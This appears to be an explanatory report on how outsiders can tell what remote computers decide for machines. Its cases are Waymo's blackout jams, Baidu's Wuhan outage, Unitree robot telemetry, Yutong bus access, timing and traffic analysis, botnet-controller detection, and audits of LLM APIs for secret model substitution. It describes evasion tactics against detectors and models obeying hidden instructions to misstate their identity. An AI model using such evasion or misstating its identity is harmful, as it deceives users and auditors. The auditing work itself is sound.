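Before Waymo explained any of this, Smith offered three guesses about what caused the jams. The power cut might have brought down the wireless networks, so no advice could reach the cars. The cars might have received the assistants' suggestions but rejected them all. Or Waymo might have managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo's account, which Smith later added to his article, fits the last guess best. The order to park also counts against a complete loss of contact, since Waymo could not have directed cars it could not reach.

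Waymo's account does not rule out that some of the cars received advice and rejected it. This makes it hard to use the event as a test of where the decision is made, because a car that has rejected advice stands as still as one that never received any. An observer would think the car was waiting for its remote centre when it had made the decision itself.

The later software change gives the best clue to whether the cars needed the answers. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, out of caution, and they had worked well enough in smaller power cuts. After the blackout it began sending the whole fleet an update that gives the cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It did not announce new sensors. If the same cars can now cross with fewer confirmations, many of December's requests came from Waymo's policy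 of having the cars ask, rather than from an inability to cross. Another large blackout would test this. The cars may now need fewer answers from the centre but depend on it more for information about outages.

The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could handle dark signals, but not how often they did so without help. Waymo did not say how many requests the cars made, how many cars got stuck or how long they waited. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, puts the San Francisco fleet at 800 to 1,000 cars, which would mean an average of about seven to nine dark signals per car.

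Waymo's Ryan McNamara told Senator Markey that the software usually resolves its own uncertainty before an assistant replies. On 20 December, some cars' software did not, so they held up traffic while they waited for slow replies.

The blackout was a poor experiment in one respect, because it changed the streets as well as the load on the centre. Police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions, and jams had formed for reasons unconnected with Waymo, so some cars would have been stuck even with instant replies. Others had to wait for somebody to come and move them. Gioino reports that Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, complained at a hearing on 2 March 2026 that police and other responders were having to move robotaxis themselves and were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for them.

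### How the queue grows

A rough calculation shows how quickly a backlog can form. All its figures are invented except Waymo's 70 assistants on duty, a number McNamara gave two months after the blackout for all the company's cities.

Suppose each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. Seventy assistants then clear 140 requests a minute. If 200 arrive every minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes it holds 600 requests. A new one has to wait for all of those:

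wait = (arrivals − answers) × minutes elapsed ÷ answers
= (200 − 140) × 10 ÷ 140 ≈ 4.3 minutes

Someone stuck behind the car would wait over four minutes for a reply that normally takes seconds. If the assistants needed 21 seconds for each request instead of 30, they would clear 200 a minute and no lasting queue would form. A centre can therefore seem to have enough staff for months and fall behind within minutes on a bad day. It also recovers slowly. If arrivals dropped to 100 a minute, the assistants would still need 15 minutes to clear the 600 waiting requests.

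Smith suspects that poor queue management can make delays spiral, a problem he says he has observed in the wider industry. Traffic could, for example, change before a reply arrives, making the reply useless and forcing the car to send another request. If this happened to a quarter of the 140 replies sent each minute, 35 extra requests would join the queue each minute, and it would grow by 95 instead of 60.

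Smith also noticed from pictures of the jams that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who answers requests in order of arrival may then spend half a minute on a car that cannot move because the car in front of it is still waiting for help. Clearing the street may require someone to choose which car to free first, which Smith thinks is hard for a system that handles each car separately.

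When cars queue for remote assistance, no assistant decides to keep a particular car at a junction. How long a car waits depends on how many people Waymo employs, how cautious it has made the software and how many other cars need help. Waymo sets all three through its policies, even if none of its staff foresaw how they would combine during a blackout.

### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped across Wuhan, China, some in the middle of the road. As far as anyone has reported, the power was on and traffic was normal, so the event is a cleaner test case than the one in San Francisco, though its cause is much less clear.

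The police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), and were still investigating the next day. "System failure" could mean a lost connection, a crashed server or a fault in the software on every car. A traffic officer said in a video that at least 100 cars were affected.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, inferred that Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan had lost their connection. Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that Zhu argued that when many cars stop at once, a breakdown in communication with the company's remote servers is more likely than a failure of the driving software. The timing does point to something the cars shared. But they also shared their software, and a faulty update or a wrong message from a working server might have stopped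 them together.

One passenger's account gives his inference some support. Lu Guanggu's car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The app still showed the trip as active, and nobody answered when he called customer service. After about half an hour, a recorded voice in the car blamed a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded, and the normally 20-minute journey took almost two hours. If he remembered the order of events correctly, the car could still drive once somebody or something had responded to it, so a dead motor or failed steering is unlikely in his case. His account does not establish whether the car stopped because it needed the centre to keep driving or because it was following a rule to stop.

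A later press report supports one of those two explanations. ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published a hundred days after the outage, states that the cars lost contact with the cloud, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping where they were. If so, the cars stopped because Baidu had designed them to, and the outage is little evidence of whether they could have driven on. But the article names no source for this explanation. It also puts the number of cars at 80 to 100 and claims that neither the SOS button nor the telephone in the cars brought effective help, which fits badly with Lu's account.

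*China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Straits Times, noted that neither the government nor Baidu had publicly disclosed details of the cause by late July. The Wuhan incident is good evidence that something the cars had in common could stop a large part of a fleet at once, but without a disclosed cause it is weak evidence about which of their decisions the centre was making.

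If Zhu is right, the two events also differed in what the centre could still do. In San Francisco, Waymo's assistants fell behind with their advice, but the company could still order its cars to park. A centre that has lost contact with its cars can neither advise them nor order them to park.

In April, China suspended new permits for the whole industry, which kept companies from enlarging their fleets, starting new tests or entering more cities. Regulators completed a safety review in late June. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that by late July some cities were gradually issuing permits again, with one of the first going to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Wuhan residents had been posting videos of Apollo Go cars back on the streets since early July, some with safety drivers inside, while ifeng reported on 9 July that most of the fleet was still under covers in remote car parks.

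### Whether a stop in traffic is good enough

An automated car that cannot continue should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. Cars in both cities stopped, but some stopped in moving traffic. Police in Wuhan reported no injuries, though videos appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending some of the stationary cars. Passengers could open the doors, but several were afraid to get out into passing traffic.

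Smith has campaigned for four years to have SAE International set a minimum requirement for the minimal risk condition in its J3016 standard, so that some stops would not qualify. If any stop counts, a car that halts in a junction and waits for help meets the Level 4 requirement as fully as one that finds a place to park. If a waiting car pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label. He wrote this earlier in 2025, without knowing what Waymo's cars did while they waited, and he thought the December jams demonstrated the problem.

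Level 3 is arguably the wrong label too, because it assumes somebody can take the wheel, and Waymo's assistants cannot steer or brake the car. But this does little to defend Waymo. A car that blocks a junction until a reply arrives is still relying on a person, and the drivers behind it are worse off if that person cannot drive it.

It is harder to say what a car should be able to do, at minimum, when the connection fails. Zhu thinks the Wuhan cars should ideally have pulled over, but that can be dangerous too, as when a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a woman along. A car whose sensors have failed may be safer staying where it is than crossing two lanes to reach the kerb. Smith's comparison with a human driver applies fairly well here. A driver whose engine dies may have to stop in her lane, but one who only wants a second opinion about a dark traffic light would not wait in the junction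 for four minutes for someone to call her back.

SAE may soon change the term "minimal risk condition" to "mitigated risk condition", which Smith regrets. The new term would better describe a car stopped in a live lane, since stopping there reduces the danger but leaves it far above the minimum.

Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had already called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and overwhelmed retrieval crews. A federal advisory committee, since disbanded, had recommended similar planning in late 2024. San Francisco had at least one of these problems a year later, when assistants were overwhelmed.

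### China's rule for cars that lose contact

China has since made its safety rules for such cars compulsory. CCTV News' *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026) reports that regulators issued the standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026 and that it is due to take effect on 1 July 2027. It applies to passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, but not to automated parking. It requires these systems to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human. Work on the standard began in 2025, so the Wuhan outage did not prompt it. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026) reports that a Baidu company helped draft it.

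According to ifeng, the draft rule requires the car's own system to carry out a reasonable control strategy when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and the system may not leave the problem to remote assistance. The industry ministry opened the draft for comment from 17 to 24 June, according to *事关自动驾驶系统安全 相关国标进一步征求意见* (Xu, 2026).

Other accounts of the drafts emphasize a narrower rule. In April, Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) described a limit on the role of remote human assistance in the driving task at Level 4. The trade site Global China EV reported that under the June version, a Level 4 system may not rely on such assistance to perform that task. This rule alone would change little, since Waymo would say that its cars already comply. The rule that ifeng describes would also apply to a car that steers itself but waits at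 a junction for an answer.

The ministry's summary of the issued standard describes when a car must begin a minimal-risk strategy and how it must carry one out, but does not mention a lost connection. TechNode notes that the final text covers remote assistance. For the exact wording, the online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) directs readers to the official text on the national standards platform. The guide's compiler used language models to prepare it and warns that it is not authoritative.

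The draft's effect depends heavily on what counts as a reasonable strategy. If ifeng is right about Wuhan, Baidu's cars did what the draft calls for: when they lost contact, they carried out their own strategy, which was to stop where they were. A rule requiring a local response would have cleared the ring road only if it also specified where a car may stop. Smith sees the lack of such a provision as a gap in J3016.

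Enforcement will combine a review of the manufacturer's safety file with tests by outside laboratories on tracks, on roads and in simulation. A laboratory could cut a car's link on a track and watch what it does, which would be a much better test than the events in either city. But a test of one car could not reproduce the failure in San Francisco, which involved hundreds of cars sending requests for help at the same time. A tester would have to simulate the fleet and the people responding to those requests. The June draft gave models that already had approval until 1 August 2028 to comply, according to Internet Info Agency (2026).

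Shanghai regulates staffing as well as the cars. According to the same online guide, its measures for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October 2026, require a minimal-risk response and oblige the operator to send someone to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes. They also set a default of one remote safety officer per car, or one for every three cars with approval. Waymo has over 40 cars for each assistant on duty. The jobs differ, since Waymo's assistants do not watch the cars, but Shanghai's ratio would have a large effect on a queue of requests. At one officer to three cars, a fleet of 900 would have 300 officers, who could answer 600 half-minute requests a minute, three times the surge in the invented example. None of them could help a car that had lost its connection, so somebody would have to go out to it.

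## What network traffic and timing reveal

A machine that depends on a remote computer exchanges data with it all day, and whoever runs the local network can record the exchange. Traffic analysis is the study of such recordings to learn which addresses a machine contacts, how much data passes, when, and in which direction.

Suppose the hotel's network engineer records the reception robot's network traffic for a day. Each time a guest speaks, the robot sends about 3 kilobytes and receives 1 kilobyte a second later, which suggests that something outside the hotel is composing the replies. At 3 a.m. the robot receives 400 megabytes, probably a software update. Once a minute it sends 200 bytes, probably to confirm that it is still running. At 14:05, with no guest nearby, it receives 300 bytes, which could be a new check-in time, an order from the supervisor or a routine acknowledgement.

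An engineer monitoring a machine's network traffic cannot tell what an encrypted message says, because only the two ends can read it. Its destination, time and approximate size stay visible because the network still has to deliver it. A battery report, a small update and an order to stop can all fit into 300 bytes, and they look equally random once encrypted.

The destination and direction of traffic can mislead too. Many companies rent computers from the same few cloud providers, so an address may identify the provider but not the company whose program runs there. The engineer also can't see whether the server passes the guest's request through a router to another company's model, because that traffic doesn't cross the hotel's network. And the machine that opens a connection is not necessarily the one making the decisions, since a robot may contact its server every minute to check for orders.

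### The search for botnet controllers

Security researchers have long looked for the hidden controllers of botnets. A botnet is a group of computers that somebody has secretly taken over, usually to send spam or attack other machines. Its operator, the botmaster, traditionally sends orders through a command server. Defenders want to find that server because blocking it can cut the botmaster off from every hijacked computer at once.

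*BotSniffer* (Gu, Zhang and Lee, 2008) describes a way to detect hijacked computers without reading the orders they receive. Hijacked computers run the same program, so they tend to react to an order in the same way at about the same time, whereas people using an ordinary website do not. The software first groups the computers on a network by the server they contact. In each period, it then checks whether a large share of a group, for example half, has started doing something suspicious, such as sending spam.

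One such coincidence proves little, so the software keeps a score. Suppose a botnet shows this crowd behaviour in 80 per cent of the periods checked and an innocent group in 15 per cent. The score then changes as follows:

crowd seen: + ln(0.80 ÷ 0.15) ≈ +1.7
no crowd seen: + ln(0.20 ÷ 0.85) ≈ −1.4

With the error limits the team chose, the software raises an alarm when the score reaches about 5.3 and clears the group when the score falls to about −4.6. Four crowds in a row are enough to trigger an alarm.

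The software detected all eight botnets in the team's tests. This result is less impressive because the team had built two of the botnets itself and run three others on its own virtual machines. In 189 days of chat traffic from a university, the software wrongly flagged 11 of 6,848 servers. Some of these false alarms occurred because several chat users had typed long rows of "@" signs at the same moment.

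A more basic weakness was that the method needed a common server to group the computers by, and some botmasters had already stopped using one. In the Storm botnet, the botmaster published orders on a file-sharing network, and each hijacked computer repeatedly requested them from its neighbours. Two computers in the same botnet could have entirely different neighbours, so a search for a shared destination would miss them.

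*BotMiner* (Gu, Perdisci and colleagues, 2008) grouped computers by the pattern of their traffic instead of its destination, comparing connections per hour, packets per connection, bytes per packet and bytes per second. It separately grouped computers that showed similar suspicious activity, then looked for computers that were grouped together both times. This method detected all eight botnets in the tests, including two without a central server, one of which was Storm. It found every member of six botnets, 258 of 259 computers in the seventh and three of four in the last. On ten days of ordinary campus traffic, it wrongly flagged between none and about 1 per cent of the computers each day.

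These tests were also partly artificial because the copies of Storm could not send spam, for legal reasons. The team relied on a separate run to argue that the spam would have been easy to spot. Even a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms when few computers are infected. On a network of 10,000 computers with ten infected, a false-alarm rate of 0.3 per cent would flag about 30 uninfected computers, three times the number of infected ones.

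The team acknowledged that botmasters could still avoid detection by randomising their traffic, imitating normal users or delaying a task for days after the order. Without a central server, finding the hijacked computers does not reveal who is giving the orders.

Both methods worked despite encryption, and encrypted traffic can even give clues to the kind of message being sent. *CoCoSpot*, a later paper on botnets, describes a method that relies largely on the lengths of successive messages. In a collection of over 87,000 command connections from more than 20 botnets, it recognised more than 88 per cent, with false alarms below 0.1 per cent. But it needed labelled examples. The hotel's engineer could make some by asking the supervisor to type over a few replies and noting the sizes of the messages, though she could not do this for an emergency stop that nobody had ever used.

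The botnet methods work much less well on robots or cars. Identical products contact the same servers at the same intervals even when nobody is giving them orders, because they all run the same timer. Botnet researchers could treat coordinated spam as a sign of a hidden order, but an ordinary fleet does few things that are so hard to explain any other way. A hundred cars stopping within a minute of receiving a message would be nearly as strong a sign, provided that nothing on the roads could have stopped them all.

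### A humanoid that reports every five minutes

In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took apart the G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, analysed its files and programs, and monitored its connections while it ran. The connections were encrypted, so he read the contents of outgoing messages by recording them inside the robot before its software encrypted them. Someone monitoring the hotel's network could not have done that.

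Within five seconds of starting, the robot connected to two servers that were traced to China. One received reports on the robot's condition, and the other handled software updates. If a connection dropped, the robot restored it automatically. A third connection, to a different address, served the robot's conversation program.

Each report was about 4.5 kilobytes. It contained the battery's charge and temperature, the robot's tilt, the position and temperature of its joints, and a list of running programs with their processor time and memory use. The robot was set to send a report every 300 seconds.

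Mayoral-Vilches also reports continuous transmission rates of about 1.03 and 0.39 megabits per second, and takes them as evidence of "sustained data flows rather than periodic updates". His totals for the ten-minute recording don't support this.

| Server | Data sent in ten minutes | Average rate this implies | Rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 187,378 bytes | 2.5 kilobits per second | 1,030 kilobits per second |
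| Secondary | 27,301 bytes | 0.4 kilobits per second | 390 kilobits per second |

At a steady 1.03 megabits per second, the robot would have sent the primary server 77 million bytes, about 400 times the recorded total. The 1.03 megabits per second is most likely the speed of the link while a message was passing. At that speed, a report takes about 1/28 of a second to send, and then the link can be almost idle for five minutes.

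Two or three reports in ten minutes would account for only about 14,000 of the 187,378 bytes. The rest may have been other messages that he does not itemise. Or the total may cover everything since the connection opened, which would match about three and a half hours of reports sent every five minutes.

The totals are also relevant to his most alarming claim, that the robot sends sound, pictures and maps of its surroundings to China. The robot has the equipment to send sound and pictures. Its microphones feed a program that listens continuously, and its software includes a component for streaming video to the cloud. But continuous video would not fit into 2.5 kilobits per second. In a shorter paper, *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) concede that their limited inspection could not confirm that such data left the robot. Ten minutes of traffic from two connections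 can't rule it out either, particularly since the table leaves out the conversation program's connection.

Mayoral-Vilches found no privacy policy, request for consent or way to opt out, and no light or sound to show that the robot was recording or transmitting. His employer, Alias Robotics, sells robot security, and both papers recommend defences of the kind it develops. This is a reason to treat the language about espionage with caution, though he also rated the G1's security above the industry average, which someone trying to sell defences would be unlikely to do.

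The team reported its findings to Unitree before publication. In late September 2025, Unitree announced that it had fixed most of the security problems users had found and would soon release the updates. Such fixes can keep intruders out, but they do not by themselves stop the robot from sending data to Unitree.

The reports show that the centre can see the robot's condition, and the update connection suggests that the centre could change the robot's policy. Neither shows that the centre made any particular decision. If the G1 steps around a chair, a report sent four minutes earlier cannot explain the step. The study contains some evidence that movement is controlled on board, because the main movement program kept the equivalent of one and a half of the robot's processor cores busy, but whoever wrote or trained that program still set its policy.

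### Remote access to a city bus

Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo area, ran a more controlled experiment in the summer of 2025, when it put two electric buses in a disused mine where no mobile signal could reach them. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL could not receive software updates over the air, while a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong could. Yutong had direct digital access to its bus for updates and diagnostics.

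Yutong's access to the bus went through a Romanian SIM card and extended to the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras were not connected to the internet, and Ruter told Fortune (2025) that no one could drive the bus remotely.

Some news outlets claimed much more than this. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) cites a German outlet's claim that the test had shown 850 buses in Norway could be controlled from China. The SIM card's country of origin is poor evidence of who sends the messages, since a company can buy mobile service in one country and run its servers in another.

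Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said the bus's communications unit had no physical connection to steering, propulsion or braking. Yutong also said it sent updates only with the operator's approval, and that they affected only comfort, displays and diagnostics.

Yutong's claims are partly compatible with Ruter's finding. Yutong could be right that nobody can reach the brakes or steering from outside and still be able to stop the bus through its battery, because a bus without power does not move. But Ruter found a route to the power supply, which is hard to reconcile with Yutong's claim that updates don't touch vehicle control.

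Later checks have not settled the disagreement. DonanımHaber's *İngiltere’de Çinli elektrikli otobüs krizi* reports that British officials also concluded that a remote shutdown was technically possible but had no evidence that anyone had tried one. Yutong points to a September 2026 audit by the accounting firm EY, commissioned by the Danish operator Movia. The audit gave Yutong top marks for complying with United Nations cybersecurity standards and for managing updates, according to The Straits Times' *China’s bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over*. This result does not contradict Ruter's finding, because a company that manages its access responsibly still has that access.

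Remote access isn't unique to Chinese vehicles. Movia's chief operating officer, Jeppe Gaard, said that any electric bus with online software could in principle be deactivated remotely, as Thubron reports in *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down*. Not all Yutong buses have this access, either. Singapore's transport authority says the ones already in its public fleet cannot receive updates over the air.

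In the terms of the hotel example, Yutong may hold an override that it has never used, while the driver makes every moment-to-moment choice. Traffic records could show the connection that would carry an override order, but records from years of ordinary trips would contain no such order. Ruter discovered the possibility of an override by examining what the connection led to inside the bus.

The bus's design is simple enough that all outside contact with critical systems passes through one point, so Ruter can isolate a bus by removing its SIM card, as Bus-News explains. Ruter is also introducing a way to delay incoming signals and inspect updates before they reach the bus. This lets it block policy changes rather than rely on Yutong's promise to ask first.

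### What a pause can show

A hotel guest cannot record the robot's traffic, but she can time its answers. The delay she measures has several parts:

delay = journey out + queue + time to produce the answer + journey back + any deliberate pause

A very short delay is the most informative because signals travel at a limited speed, about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a robot reacts to something unexpected within 10 milliseconds, any computer that worked out the reaction must be within 1,000 kilometres, since the signal has to go there and back. In practice the computer must be much closer, because it also needs time to work out the reaction.

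Long delays are harder to interpret. If the reception robot answers questions about the lift almost at once but takes a second to answer requests for a room, it may be sending the room requests to a remote model. But a larger model on board could be just as slow.

A person at the other end may leave a more distinctive pattern, because she can type only one reply at a time. If a supervisor takes six seconds to read a question and type a reply, and guests in two lobbies speak at the same moment, one waits six seconds and the other twelve. A hosted model might answer both within two. Somebody who timed all eight lobbies could look for these overlapping delays, much as Gu and his colleagues looked for computers that acted together. An overloaded server can also make guests in several lobbies wait, so this pattern would not prove that a person was typing.

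Buffering (fetching or storing something before it is needed) can hide the remote computer altogether. The robot that Liu and colleagues simulated fetches its targets in advance, so it can set off without a pause even though a remote model chose where it should go. A reception robot could likewise store a hosted model's answers to common questions and repeat them instantly.

Designers can also add delay on purpose. If the hotel robot's maker held every reply until two seconds had passed, to sound more natural, fast local answers and slightly slower remote ones would take equally long. One of the botnets that Gu and his colleagues built waited a random time before each contact with its server. This defeated a timing test on a single computer, but comparing the whole group of computers still exposed the botnet.

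An onlooker can't tell why a robotaxi pauses. Suppose a Waymo car stops at some cones, waits eight seconds and drives on. A remote assistant may have told it which lane was closed, or the software may have worked that out before the assistant replied. Waymo says the software usually does. If a network record showed that a message reached the car one second before it moved, the first explanation would be more likely. But the software might have been about to move anyway, and the message might have been advice to wait.

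## Whether users can find out which model answers them

Chat users can learn little from a pause about which model answered them, but far more from the text. In Bruckner's *One Token Is Enough* (2026), Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times it was asked for a random number between 1 and 100, while Llama 3.3 favoured 53 and Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Someone who pays for Llama and keeps getting 42 has reason to be suspicious, but a single 42 proves nothing, because any of these models might produce it.

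The model name shown in a chat window does not prove which model answered either. The window displays whatever name the server sends, and nothing ties that name to the computation that produced the reply. The same is true of a programming interface (API), through which one company's software sends requests to another's. The request includes a model name and the returned data usually does too, but a provider could swap the model without changing the names.

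Asking a model what it is isn't a reliable way to find out. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, gave models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba a hidden instruction to call themselves Meta's LLaMA, and the models mostly did so. Even without such an instruction, models could name their family and developer but gave their size or degree of compression correctly less than 5 per cent of the time.

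### Declared switches and hidden ones

Some providers disclose that they switch models. Anthropic does so with notices and labels, and Microsoft includes the model name in the data its router returns. With this disclosed routing or fallback, a user who trusts the company can read the label to find out which model answered.

Model substitution means serving a different or altered model from the one advertised. The usual motive is to save money. A provider can use a smaller model, an older one, or a quantized copy, whose weights (the numbers the model learned in training) are stored with fewer digits so that it runs on less hardware. Cai and colleagues note that a busy provider may also divert requests to whichever version has spare capacity.

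Substituting one model for another seems to be common among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared such resellers' replies with those from the official services. According to *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), that survey tested 24 combinations of reseller and model, and 11 failed an identity check. In one case, a small model called GLM-4-9B was answering in place of GPT-5. The 24 combinations came from only three resellers, so the failure rate may not hold for others.

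A larger audit of OpenRouter, a mainstream marketplace, found much less substitution. OpenRouter passes requests to many hosting companies, each of which offers models at its own endpoints, the addresses that receive requests. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) tested 96 endpoints offering 13 openly published models, and 92 behaved like the model they advertised. One endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick answered like Google's Gemma 4. Of the 94 models in Parikh's collection, 90 matched its answers more closely than Maverick did. Its bills also matched the way Gemma 4 splits text into tokens, the words and word pieces that models process, and it called itself Gemma 4 when asked. A model's description of itself is weak evidence, but a host passing off Gemma as Llama would be unlikely to instruct it to call itself Gemma.

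### Counting sevens

These tests compare a set of replies from the service with a set from a trusted copy of the advertised model. If both sets come from the same model with the same settings, they should differ only by chance.

Suppose the hotel's programmer pays a provider for a model whose weights are public, so she can run a genuine copy herself. She asks it many times for a number from 1 to 10, and it answers "7" in 60 per cent of trials. A cheaper substitute would answer "7" in 40 per cent. She wants no more than a 5 per cent chance of accusing an honest provider and an 80 per cent chance of catching a dishonest one. If *p* is the share of sevens she would get from the dishonest provider, she needs about

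queries = ((1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*))) ÷ (0.6 − *p*))²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent she chose. If the provider has replaced the model entirely, *p* is 0.4 and she needs 47 queries. If it sends a tenth of its traffic to the substitute, the share of sevens is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58 per cent, and she needs about 4,700 queries.

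| Share of traffic substituted | Share of sevens | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40% | 47 |
| Half | 50% | 190 |
| A quarter | 55% | 760 |
| A tenth | 58% | 4,700 |

The difference she is looking for is now a tenth as large, so she needs a hundred times as many queries, because the number grows with the square of that factor. A provider can therefore hide by substituting rarely, but if it substitutes another model for only a tenth of its traffic, it gives up nine-tenths of the saving. The calculation also assumes that she knows the 60 per cent exactly. If she had to estimate it from an equal number of replies from her own copy, she would need roughly twice as many replies from both the provider and her copy.

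### Comparing whole replies

A sentence contains more evidence than a digit. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole replies with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. Their software lines up two replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they match. It averages these counts within each collection and between the two:

discrepancy = similarity within the trusted replies + similarity within the service's replies − 2 × similarity between the two collections

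Suppose the models in the hotel example answer either "7" or "3". Two replies from the genuine model then match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and so do two from the substitute. A reply from one model matches a reply from the other with probability 0.48. The discrepancy is 0.52 + 0.52 − 0.96 = 0.08. If the substitute answers only a tenth of the traffic, the discrepancy falls to 0.0008, a hundredth as much, so the programmer needs a hundred times as many queries.

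Chance alone produces some discrepancy between the two collections of replies. To find out how much, the software can repeatedly pool all the replies, split them at random into two new groups and recalculate the discrepancy. If only a few of many random splits give a discrepancy as large as the original, the two collections probably came from different sources.

Gao and colleagues tried this test on models that they had quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that marks their text as machine-made). With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent, so in a typical setting it detected the change in about three trials out of four. When one model was completely replaced by another, the test detected every swap except those between close relatives in the Llama family, where it missed about a quarter.

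The team then bought replies from nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Of 31 endpoints, 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. One was about as far from the genuine Llama as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but Perplexity had not necessarily replaced the model. The endpoint's replies varied less than the genuine model's, which a change in the randomness setting could also cause. The paper discloses that Percy Liang had co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test, and states that no audited company saw the results before publication.

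A provider might notice someone sending the same 25 prompts repeatedly. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this by sending each prompt only once and taking the prompts from real users' conversations. The auditor also gives each prompt to her own copy of the genuine model 100 times. She scores every reply by how high its tokens ranked in the genuine model's list of likely next tokens, then finds where the service's reply falls among her 100. If the service runs the genuine model, its replies are equally likely to land at any rank, so too many near the top or bottom indicate that the service differs from her copy in some way.

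In most of the team's experiments, this test detected more than the Gao test, but it barely detected mild compression. Its power, averaged over every share of substituted traffic from none to all, was 0.64 for a Llama model with its weights cut to 4 bits each and 0.39 for a Gemma model cut the same way. For Gemma and Mistral models at 8 bits, it was about 0.05, which is the rate at which the test wrongly flags honest providers.

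*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, aims at partial substitution, the hard case in the table. It measures how surprising the genuine model finds each reply, in relation to the model's own replies:

score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

If the genuine model's replies to a prompt have an average total surprise of about 120, with a standard deviation of 8, a reply with a total of 150 scores 3.75 because it is that many standard deviations above the average. The software counts the replies that score above 3. Under a normal distribution, an honest provider would produce about one such reply in 740. A provider that uses a substitute model for a tenth of its replies would include about 20 substitute replies in a batch of 200, and a few that score above 3 would be enough to reveal the substitution. The hotel programmer needed 4,700 queries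 because a substitute's "7" looks exactly like a genuine "7", but a longer reply can look wrong by itself.

When 10 per cent of requests went to a different model, the audit in *API-TAIL* detected the substitution with 200 requests at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes of computing. In one of the other three settings, some requests to Qwen3.8-27B went to the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, on the developer's own platform. The audit never detected this substitution when it affected 10 per cent of requests, and detected it only 7 per cent of the time when it affected a quarter. This gap is serious because an older release of the same model is one of the most likely substitutes. Another limitation is that the team tested its own product on mixtures it had made itself.

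### One word at a time

Bruckner took the opposite approach and limited each reply to a single word. He asked 165 models for things like a random number, a favourite colour or a coin flip, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Collecting the 326,047 replies cost 34.44 dollars. To check an endpoint, an auditor compares how often it gives each answer with how often a trusted service does, and rejects it if the difference exceeds a set limit. With the limit set so that both kinds of error were equally common, the test rejected 7.3 per cent of genuine models and accepted 7.3 per cent of impostors. With only 240 queries, both error rates were 9.5 per cent.

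As with the botnet detectors, false alarms can outnumber correct detections when cheating is rare. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints served the wrong model, this test would flag about 46 of them, along with about 69 that served the right one. A failed test is therefore better treated as a reason to run another.

Parikh's method also uses one-word answers, but it is meant to identify the model rather than only check a claim. It relies on unusual answers. Asked to name a smell, most models say "lavender", and a model that says "petrichor" tends to say it again. Suppose one candidate gave "petrichor" in six of eight earlier samples and another never did. The method adds a small allowance for answers missing from the samples, so with 20 possible answers it estimates the probabilities at 0.61 and 0.01. A single "petrichor" then makes the first candidate 61 times as likely as the second, and further answers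 multiply these odds. With forty answers, the method identified the right model among 94 in 92.5 per cent of trials. Because it always picks one of the 94, it will misidentify any model outside the collection.

The same fingerprints can suggest which model another was built from. Bruckner and Parikh both found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, answers almost exactly like a version of Alibaba's open model Qwen3 235B. Parikh points out that this resemblance does not prove that one model came from the other.

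### Honest providers that fail the test

Hosts can serve the right weights and still produce different text. They choose how random the replies are, discourage repeated words to varying degrees, and sometimes insert instructions ahead of the customer's message. Few document these choices. Zhu and colleagues traced one difference to a single missing space, which Hugging Face's service left out at the start of each reply from a Mistral model. This shifted every character by one position, so the test that counts matching positions flagged the service in every trial. After the team restored the space, the test flagged it in 21 per cent of trials.

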